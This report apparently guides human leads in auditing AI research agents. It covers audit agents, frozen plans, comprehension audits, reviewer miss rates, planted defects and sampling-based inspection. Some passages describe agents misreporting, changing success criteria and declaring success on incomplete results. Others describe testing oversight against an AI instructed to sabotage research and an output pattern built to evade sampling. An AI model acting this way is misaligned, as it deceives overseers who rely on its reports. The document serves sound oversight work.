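When allowed to finish, the original model gets 38 of its 60 cut-off answers right, and the retrained model gets 8 of its 15 right. The remaining gain is five questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Retraining mainly made the model's answers shorter.

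Reruns are also the best way to test a reviewer's objections. Maier reports that a guest editor of the agents' journal turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor.

Referees who read only the text had trouble recognising when a flaw had been fixed. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. A lead may make the same mistake by reading about a weakness and recording it as a defect without testing whether it matters.

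### Questioning the worker and recording the defect

The lead examines the files before questioning the worker agent, so that the lead can check its answers. The lead starts with an open question, asking why the original model got more questions wrong. The worker replies that the model made more reasoning errors, which is plausible but unsupported. The lead then asks how many of each model's answers reached the length limit. The worker counts them and reports 60 and 15, which the lead can confirm from the files.

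If the lead had first asked whether the limit explained the gain, the worker might have agreed just because the question suggested it. The lead can reduce the influence of later events by questioning a copy of the worker that has only the conversation up to the point where it chose the evaluation script. When the worker's explanation conflicts with the log of its actions, the log is better evidence.

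The defect record needs enough detail for someone else to act on it:

- Conclusion affected: the claim that worked solutions improved the model's reasoning.
- Cause: the shared evaluation script stops answers at 512 tokens by default.
- Other work at risk: any experiment that used this script to compare models whose answers differ in length.
- Missing check: the script should report the share of answers that reach the limit for each model, and stop with a warning if the share exceeds 1%.

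The lead now opens the manager's verdict, which reads "Approved. Code matches method and numbers match result files." Both statements are true, so repeating the same checks more carefully would not have helped. The remedy is to add the missing check. Other agents can search for affected experiments and rerun them, while the lead confirms a few of the results.

### What helps a reviewer find errors

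A lead can hand some of this work to an audit agent, an AI agent that uses a finished experiment's records to answer questions about it. Queen and colleagues tested the idea with eight machine-learning researchers. The team used AI to write a paper about one of their system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and then to insert 36 errors that misrepresented the code or logs. The team left out proposed errors that were obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available.

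Each researcher had an hour to review the paper and timed themselves. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code. They could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools. The other four also received the project's full records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
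| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. One group also had both better records and AI help, so the study can't separate their effects. Researchers with an ordinary coding agent and no extra records might have done nearly as well. Even with the audit agent, people missed about 90% of the inserted errors. Some of the unmatched reports may be genuine errors in the original paper rather than false alarms.

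The inserted errors were also the kind an audit agent should be good at finding, because the paper contradicted the records. The mathematics experiment contains no such contradiction. An audit agent could have counted the cut-off answers in seconds, but someone would first have had to think of asking for the count.

There is firmer evidence that records help auditors. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by their system and altered 25 to make them false. They scored AI auditors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false claims an auditor catches with the share of the claims it flags that are in fact false. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with the report alone. In a similar comparison by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor judging whether research was flawed was right 51% of the time when it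 saw only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The layout of the records matters too. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on reports and records from two other systems, and the auditors did worse. In one case, a falsified report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues designed the best-performing record system themselves, but the examples of missed errors support their explanation that layout affects what auditors catch.

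Good records can also limit how much work is lost to a defect. An audit agent traced suspicious predictions in the protein project to a download of the test data, and identified the round of work when it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to its state before that round, blocked the download and continued from there. Without saved states, they might have had to discard the whole project.

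### Records to create before the experiment

Someone has to decide before the work starts which records to keep. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, discusses the need to know which methods an agent used, which files it opened and which sources it left out. A polished write-up may omit all of this information.

The lead also needs a copy of the original plan that the worker could not rewrite. *FARS* (2026), on the automated research system whose papers Pal and Mueller analysed, lists ways agents depart from a plan, such as adding experiments nobody requested, changing the criteria for success, or declaring success on incomplete results. A lead can recognise these changes only by comparing the result with that copy.

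Freezing the write-up provides that version. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents described each method in a short paper before training began. *CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for brain-imaging research, applies the same idea to statistical analysis. An agent turns the research question into a plan that fixes the outcome to measure, the variables to adjust for and the standard for success. Software then computes a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent can read the outcome data only after the hash has been computed.

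Other projects freeze the experiment itself before it runs. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design by people and agents, the system creates a fixed record of each run before the job joins the queue, including the code version, every setting, and hashes of the data and software environment. For 11 of the 12 studies, the team also registered predictions before seeing results, so a lead can fairly judge whether a result is surprising. *SlowLab* (2026) describes a stricter lock, in which the main run would not start unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes.

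Freezing matters because a research agent can quickly try many versions of an experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can vary the model, the prompt and the sampling settings until they get the result they want. The paper is about experiments on AI agents, but a worker agent running its own experiment has most of the same choices.

Freezing a plan stops people and agents from changing it to suit the results, but it doesn't fix flaws already in the plan. It would not have prevented the defect in the mathematics experiment, because the frozen plan would have included the 512-token limit. Freezing also offers little protection if the worker ran an unrecorded trial before writing the plan, so the software that launches jobs should write the log, and the worker should not be able to edit it. An audit agent should also have read-only access so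 that it cannot alter the evidence.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes records that would save a lead much of the work in the table. The research agent can add entries but not change earlier ones. The records include the plans, every instruction from a person or managing agent, and each claim with its evidence and a note of whether it is exploratory. A single command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI. With this command, the lead could trace the headline numbers in a few of the 15 minutes and spend the rest on the data.

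### The cost of reading everything

A deep review samples the data and concentrates on the main claim. Checking every step takes longer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search the web and write reports, two specialists in language processing independently checked the complete records of 20 research tasks. The records contained about 155 actions and 286 claims each, or roughly 8,800 items in total. One pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, at 10 to 20 seconds per item.

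That is between 75 minutes and two and a half hours per task, so the two hours in the example week are realistic for this kind of work. At the same rate, 30 tasks would take between 38 and 75 hours. But the specialists were checking claims against web pages and did not have to retrain models or rerun code. An experiment with a large codebase could take much longer to review, and a lead might then have to review fewer than 30 outputs or check only the evidence for the main claim.

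Using two independent readers doubles the checking time. Zhan and colleagues used two specialists because they wanted reliable labels for improving an automated checker. The specialists agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion and repeated the process three times, which at the stated rate comes to 150 to 300 hours of checking. A lead could reserve a second reader for outputs on which an expensive decision depends.

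### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people responsible for research as well as the research. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question a team about a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. A contribution might be a completed experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models. It may include hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results have to understand the whole contribution.

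The auditors follow the team's work and choose contributions to audit because they are important or novel, because they show signs of having received too little human attention, or at random. They study the code, results and history without telling the team. If this convinces them that the team understands the work or that the risk is low, they can drop the audit and explain why in writing. They can't drop audits of randomly selected contributions, because that would bias the results. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

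The team learns of the audit shortly before the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. Its members explain what they built, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they reached the results. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They have to say which answers depend on things they learned after finishing the work. Only one member needs to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

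The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They then give one of three grades:

- A pass means that the team understands every aspect examined well enough. The auditors may still recommend improvements.
- A conditional pass means that the team has a gap in a less critical area, and has to close it by a deadline.
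- A failure means that the team lacks an important piece of knowledge or shows a general pattern of poor understanding.

After a failure, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions remain during the appeal.

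Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built software that ranks newly trained models and sends the best to other groups. The team's lead tells the auditors that the software excludes runs that stop early. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

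In the other case, an engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark, reran the test on a different machine with a new seed, and reported the second result. The engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened, with a recommendation to analyse errors more rigorously. A comprehension audit can therefore pass an unsound experiment. A lead doing a deep review would still need to check whether the swing changed the conclusion.

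Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does, so they don't require teams to know more than the field does. They use short notice and unplanned follow-up questions to discourage cramming. To prevent scapegoating, they make understanding a collective responsibility and rule out disciplinary action. The promise not to discipline anyone may be hard to keep when a poor answer can halt a release and everyone knows who gave it.

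The conflict of interest is harder to resolve. Auditors may depend on a laboratory for income or access, and competition gives laboratories a reason to weaken the process. Bodkin and colleagues would rather laboratories did not choose their own auditors, and they see legal requirements as the strongest safeguard. They accept that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that most of these rely on a handful of companies to cooperate voluntarily.

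Another objection is that AI reviewers could make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, so people should remain able to explain the work until someone does. This argument doesn't establish that teams with better understanding produce fewer defects, which only a trial could show.

No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial with two full-time auditors and at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of seeing a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding onboarding and arranging access. Each audit would therefore take about 45 auditor-hours, compared with two hours for a deep review in the example week. The trial would test whether auditors agree with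 one another and can prepare in the time allowed. But if they found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective.

The proposal points to a problem in the example week, when the lead reviews 30 of the 900 approved outputs. If an auditor asked about one of the other 870, there might be no person who could explain it. The lead can't review them all, but can reserve some deep reviews for the experiments that support the team's most important conclusions.

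## How often human reviewers miss defects

Most of the calculations so far have treated the lead's verdicts as correct or assumed that the lead catches 60% of defects. There is little direct evidence on how well people review AI research. In the small trial by Queen and colleagues, even the reviewers with an audit agent found only about a tenth of the inserted errors. The largest trials come from medical journals, where researchers planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported.

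### Errors planted in manuscripts

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues followed about 600 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-taught package, and a control group received neither. The reviewers got the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

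In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 522 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The averages for the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Dropouts may explain some of the rise, because people who reviewed only the first paper found fewer of its errors than the others did (2.11 against 2.67).

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Self-taught package | Day of training |
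|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for reviewers' scores on the first paper. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

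Reviewers may have noticed more than they reported. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. In *Times Higher Education*, one reviewer from an earlier *BMJ* test described listing three fatal flaws, then stopping and offering to look for more if the journal wanted them.

Reviewers are also more likely to notice that a paper is flawed if it has many errors. In the control group, 76% of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors. A reviewer with a 29% chance of finding each error has a 95% chance of finding at least one of nine, if the chances are independent. If an experiment has only one defect, as the mathematics experiment did, the chance is 29%. A lead who has the code, data and logs should do better than someone reading a manuscript, but it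 is unclear how much better.

Reviewers also differed a good deal in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had been equally good, it would have been at most about 1.4. An average from journal reviewers is therefore a poor guide to any one lead's catch rate, which has to be measured separately.

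A study's result can influence how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, although the methods were identical. A lead could guard against this by having software hide which model scored better until the lead has checked the code and data.

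### Rare defects

Every manuscript in these trials contained errors, but only 4% of approved outputs in the example week do. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in people searching images for a target. When they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

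Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study. But motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people probably try harder when they think the patients are real.

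How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how often targets appear overall. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A lead who sees some defect every week may still overlook a type that appears once in a thousand outputs.

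Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. *Sensitivity* is a person's ability to tell defective items from sound ones. The *decision threshold* is how much evidence they need before they call an item defective. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence, but their sensitivity didn't consistently change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the threshold, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

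The distinction is useful because a lead can lower their threshold more easily than they can acquire skill. Suppose a lead catches 60% of defects and wrongly suspects 2% of sound outputs. The standard model assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for sound and defective outputs. Under that model, lowering the threshold enough to catch 75% of defects would raise the rate of false suspicions to about 5%. In 30 reviews, the lead would find 0.9 defects on average instead of 0.7, and wrongly suspect about 1.5 sound outputs instead of 0.6. The lower threshold is worthwhile if the lead can clear a sound output with a test that takes little effort, such as the longer token limit in the mathematics experiment.

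Some of this evidence won't apply to reviewing research. In most of the experiments, people looked at an image for a few seconds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that some misses come from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly, which has no obvious equivalent in a two-hour review. A tendency to demand more evidence before reporting a defect seems likelier to apply. The 4% defect rate in the example week is in the range that most low-prevalence experiments used.

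In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several remedies that failed, including delaying the response and showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Another team asked people to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. That removed the effect, but the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the chosen item really was the target. A research lead can write down the weakest point of every output, however sound it looks, and can often settle whether it is a defect by testing it.

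In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. This is a reason to keep review sessions short, although the best length for research review is unknown. Thirty reviews of two hours each come to six a day over a five-day week. Three people could each do two a day, but someone would then have to measure each person's catch rate.

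### Deference to the manager's approval

Reviewers are also more likely to miss defects in the approved outputs because a machine has already judged them sound. People who receive automated advice tend to check less and to follow the advice even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the doctors who saw only correct recommendations scored 85%. Both groups had been trained to use AI.

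Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Neither team tested a group without AI advice, so part of each gap may come from correct advice helping people rather than wrong advice misleading them.

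A lead should therefore not read the AI manager's verdict until the end of the review, as in the mathematics experiment. But hiding the verdict achieves nothing if the whole sample comes from approved outputs, because the lead then already knows every verdict. The lead also reviews some rejected outputs to estimate the manager's miss rate, so software can remove the verdicts and shuffle these outputs together with the approved ones. In the example week, a sample of 24 approved and 6 rejected outputs would contain about one defect that the manager missed and five that it caught, so 20% of the sample would be defective, compared with 4% of the approved outputs alone.

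### Planted defects

The most direct way to measure a lead's catch rate is to have them review outputs that someone else knows are defective. Airports already test their screeners this way. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, a system required in many countries, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit breast screening with inserted cases like the ones they used.

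In a research team, a colleague or a separate agent would put a defect into a sound output and record what they changed. The lead would review the output like any other and learn only after giving a verdict that the defect was planted. The software would have to keep the altered output out of later experiments and out of the estimated defect rate.

If the lead finds 6 of 10 planted defects, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The table gives exact binomial intervals for this result and for the same rate with more planted defects.

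| Planted defects found | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | 20 hours |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% | 100 hours |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% | 200 hours |

Ten planted defects take up a third of the lead's week and still leave a wide interval for the lead's catch rate. If the lead finds defects in 3% of real outputs, the true defect rate could be from 3.4% to 11.5%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 3%. Planting two defects a week would take four hours of weekly review and produce 50 results in 25 weeks, though the lead's catch rate might change over that time.

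Planted defects may also make the lead more alert. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the target after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In the example week, the same proportion would be five planted outputs among 30 reviews. In another experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, but every planted target was a T. They found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. A lead who saw only planted data leaks might likewise get better at finding leaks but not other defects.

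Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planting defects is therefore useful mainly for measuring how often reviewers miss them, though it may also make reviewers more alert.

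Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned the right answer after every trial, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted defects has the opposite effect because it reminds the lead that defects exist.

### Two independent reviewers

A team can also estimate the catch rate without planting defects, by having two people review the same outputs separately. This method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Ecologists mark and release a batch of animals, then catch a second batch and use the share with marks to estimate the whole population.

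Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defective outputs and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If that rate holds for all the defective outputs, the first reviewer's 12 are 60% of the total:

total defective = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds / finds in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The first reviewer found 12 defects and the second found 10, including 6 of the first's 12, so together they found 16. The second reviewer's catch rate was therefore 50%, which gives an estimated total of 20 defects, 4 of them missed by both. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for the true total runs from 16 to about 25.

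The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If they share blind spots, it underestimates the total number of defective outputs. For example, suppose 30 outputs are defective, and 10 of them have a kind of defect that neither reviewer can recognise. The reviewers could still find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 20. Neither reviewer would have found 14 of the defective outputs, compared with the formula's estimate of 4, and the first reviewer's true catch rate would be 40%, compared with an estimate of 60%. A correlation of about 0.3 between their finds is enough to cause an error of this size.

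Such correlation is likely, because some defects are harder to see than others. In the experiments in *Errors in visual search* (2024), people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but missed more of the faint ones consistently. If research review works the same way, a second reviewer will catch many of the defects the first missed through carelessness, but few of the difficult ones. Specialisation has the reverse effect. If one reviewer mostly checks code and the other mostly checks data, they will find few of the same defects, and the formula will overestimate the total.

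The method also needs many defects. Two reviewers would each have to spend 1,000 hours examining 500 random approved outputs to encounter 20 defective ones. Each could encounter about as many in 48 hours by examining 24 rejected outputs. But the AI manager has already recognised the defects in those outputs, so people may also find them easier to spot. The resulting catch rate would then probably overstate how often people catch the defects that the manager misses.

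### Defects that surface later

Some missed defects become apparent when a result fails to replicate or another worker agent builds on it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies track these cases systematically. For randomly selected code changes, data analyses and logs of how training runs were monitored, a company would record:

- whether a person reviewed the output, what kind of review it was, and how much AI helped;
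- what defects came to light and how serious they were;
- whether someone found each defect during review, after review but before production, or in production.

The company could then compare defect rates between levels of review and measure how long defects take to surface. Chan and colleagues expect this to take companies the most effort of all their suggestions for tracking oversight. The comparison could also mislead if people review the riskiest work most carefully, because carefully reviewed work may then appear to have more defects. Assigning the level of review at random would prevent that.

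A lead can calculate a catch rate from the same records by dividing the defects found in review by all the defects eventually found in the reviewed outputs. The result is usually too high, because some defects are never found. Over 25 weeks like the example week, the lead would review 750 random approved outputs, about 30 of them defective. A lead who caught 60% of the defects would find 18 and miss 12. If half of the missed defects surfaced within a year, the calculated catch rate would be 18 out of 24, or 75%.

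Hindsight can also distort estimates of how often reviewers miss defects. When a patient develops breast cancer, radiologists may look back at earlier mammograms to see whether someone missed it. Evans and colleagues cite miss rates of 10% to 35% from studies of this kind. The rates vary partly with whether the person looking back knows about the later diagnosis. To find out whether a review should have caught a defect, a lead could mix the output in with others and give them all to a new reviewer without mentioning the defect.

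### Whether planted defects resemble real ones

A catch rate measured with planted defects applies only to defects that are about as hard to find. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, and more than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. Suppose a lead catches 80% of data leaks but only 20% of mistaken interpretations. If the planted defects are an equal mix of the two, the measured catch rate will be 50%. If nine in ten real defects are mistaken interpretations, the lead's catch rate on real defects is 26%.

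People tend to plant errors that contradict the code or logs, because those are easy to define and score. A planted set may therefore include nothing like the token limit in the mathematics experiment. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that current checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

One remedy is to plant only defects that have already got past a reviewer. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues inserted came from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal. A research team could send altered outputs to the AI manager first and plant only the ones it approves. If the manager misses 30% of defects, the team would need to alter about 33 outputs to obtain 10, which agents could do with little effort. The team could also take defects that escaped review in earlier weeks and recreate them in new experiments, as long as the lead does not recognise them.

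Agents can also plant the errors used to test reviewers. Among other metrics, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how often a company's oversight catches an AI instructed to sabotage research. This test is a good way to prepare for deliberate deception, but an agent trying to hide an error may leave different traces from one that makes an honest mistake.

A team can't plant a kind of defect that nobody has recognised, and a second reviewer doesn't help if neither reviewer can recognise it. The team may still discover it when a later experiment fails, and can then add it to the set of planted defects.

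## Changing the sampling rate as results come in

A lead who always reviews 30 outputs a week checks a reliable AI manager as closely as one that has started to approve bad work. Factories had the same problem, and from the 1940s statisticians devised rules that raise or lower the amount of inspection according to what inspectors find. The calculations here assume that the lead recognises every defect, except where they include a catch rate.

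### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for goods that leave a production line one after another instead of in batches. Statisticians now call it CSP-1. A lead would apply it like this:

1. Review every approved output until *i* in a row are sound.
2. Then review only a fraction *f*, chosen at random.
3. After finding a defect, go back to reviewing every output.

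Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average length of each phase. If a share *p* of outputs is defective, full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) outputs and sampling lasts 1/(fp). Dividing the number of outputs reviewed by the number produced gives:

average share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose the lead sets *i* to 10 and *f* to 1/50. With 4% of outputs defective, full checking lasts about 12.6 outputs. Sampling then lasts 1,250 outputs, of which the lead reviews 25. In total, the lead reviews 37.6 of every 1,263 outputs, or about 3%.

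| Share of approved outputs that are defective | Average share reviewed | Reviews in a week of 900 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 20 |
| 4% | 3.0% | 27 |
| 8% | 4.5% | 40 |
| 20% | 16% | 144 |
| 40% | 77% | 694 |

These are long-run averages. Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formula is very accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items. At a 4% defect rate, the lead's first week would take about 39 reviews instead of 27, because it begins with full checking.

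The plan reacts slowly to deterioration. Since the lead reviews one output in 50 during sampling, an average of 49 defective outputs pass before the lead finds one, whatever the defect rate. At a higher defect rate, those 49 just pass sooner. The lead would have a 97% chance of noticing a jump to 20% within a week's 900 outputs, and a 76% chance of noticing a jump to 8%.

Dodge designed the plan to limit the average defect rate after inspection, assuming that the process is stable and the inspector replaces each defective item found. With these settings the limit is about 18%, which is far too high for research. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without a stable process, but here it rises to 82%. The defect rate reaches that limit if every output is sound during full checking and defective during sampling. Each cycle would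 then have 10 sound outputs followed by an average of 50 defective ones, of which the lead would catch one. Hryniewicz reports the objection that only an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector would produce such a pattern.

CSP-1 also returns to full checking after a single defect, which may be bad luck. Under a later version, CSP-2, the lead keeps sampling after a defect and resumes full checking only if another appears within the next *k* sampled outputs. With *k* also set to 10, the average falls to 20 reviews a week at a 4% defect rate and 82 at 20%. CSP-3 adds some protection against a sudden change by having the inspector check the next four items after any defect, which is a day's work for a lead.

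### When full checking exceeds the lead's capacity

CSP-1 needs more than the lead's 30 reviews a week once the defect rate passes about 5%. At 20%, it would need 288 hours of review a week. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a later sampling standard, permits continuous sampling only where there is enough space, equipment and staff to inspect everything when required. A research lead can't meet that condition. Even reviewing ten sound outputs in a row takes 20 hours, a third of the lead's week, and the AI manager approves about 300 more outputs in that time.

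The lead should therefore pause the manager's approvals when the plan calls for full checking. Worker agents can continue their experiments, but their outputs stay provisional and nobody builds on them. The lead checks randomly chosen outputs from those awaiting approval until ten in a row are sound, then returns the rest to the normal sampling rate. If the team has several managers, only the one whose work contained the defect needs to stop approving outputs.

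The pause also needs a limit, or a bad manager could use up all the lead's time. Hryniewicz describes an earlier military standard that limits how many items can be inspected in one spell of full checking. Once that limit is reached, inspection stops until corrective action has been taken. Suppose the lead sets the limit at 20 outputs, which take 40 hours to review. The chance of finding ten sound outputs in a row within the limit is 93% at a 4% defect rate and 32% at a 20% defect rate. Past the limit, further reviews would mostly confirm that something is wrong, so the lead's time is better spent finding the cause.

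### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

For work that arrives in batches, ISO 2859-1 has several levels of inspection and rules for moving between them. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out the main conditions:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30 |
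| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Tightened to no acceptance at all | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, when a plan allows at most one defective item in a sample, each passed batch adds 2 to the switching score and each failed batch resets it to zero. Reaching 30 takes 15 passes in a row. In the chapter's example, which has higher limits, the inspector samples 125 items at the normal level and passes the batch if no more than five are defective. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but allows only three defective items. Reduced inspection needs only 50 items.

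Tightening therefore doesn't have to cost more reviews. A lead whose normal plan is 30 reviews with an acceptance number of 1 can tighten it by accepting a week only if all 30 outputs are sound. The chapter describes a simple scheme of this kind, which Romboski proposed in 1969. The inspector tightens after any failed batch and goes back to normal after any pass. If the normal and tightened plans pass a batch with probabilities P_N and P_T, the long-run share that passes is:

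P_T / ((1 − P_N) + P_T)

| True defect rate | Always accept on 0 or 1 | Always accept on 0 only | Switch between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 74% | 95% |
| 2% | 88% | 55% | 82% |
| 4% | 66% | 29% | 46% |
| 8% | 30% | 8% | 10% |

With the same 30 reviews, switching passes nearly as many good weeks as the lenient plan and nearly as few bad weeks as the strict one, because it uses the previous week's result as extra evidence. This advantage depends on quality persisting from week to week. If the defect rate jumps to 8% after a good week, the lead is still using the normal plan and has a 30% chance of accepting the first bad week.

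ISO's rules are slow when a batch takes a week. After a jump to 8%, the lead would take about three weeks to move to tightened inspection and more than five further weeks to stop accepting work. By then the manager would have approved over 7,000 outputs. A factory that inspects several batches a day finishes the same sequence in a few days. A lead could reasonably stop approvals after two failed weeks in a row.

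Some rules in the older US standard suit research well. The Department of Defense counts only a batch's first inspection, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting failed work. It also applies the switching rules to each class of defect separately, so a lead who did the same could tighten review for data leaks while keeping other checks at the normal level. *MIL-STD-1916* adds that an inspector may return from tightened to normal inspection only once someone has corrected the cause of the defects. Without that condition, a lead might relax review after five good weeks that were only luck.

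### Skip-lot sampling

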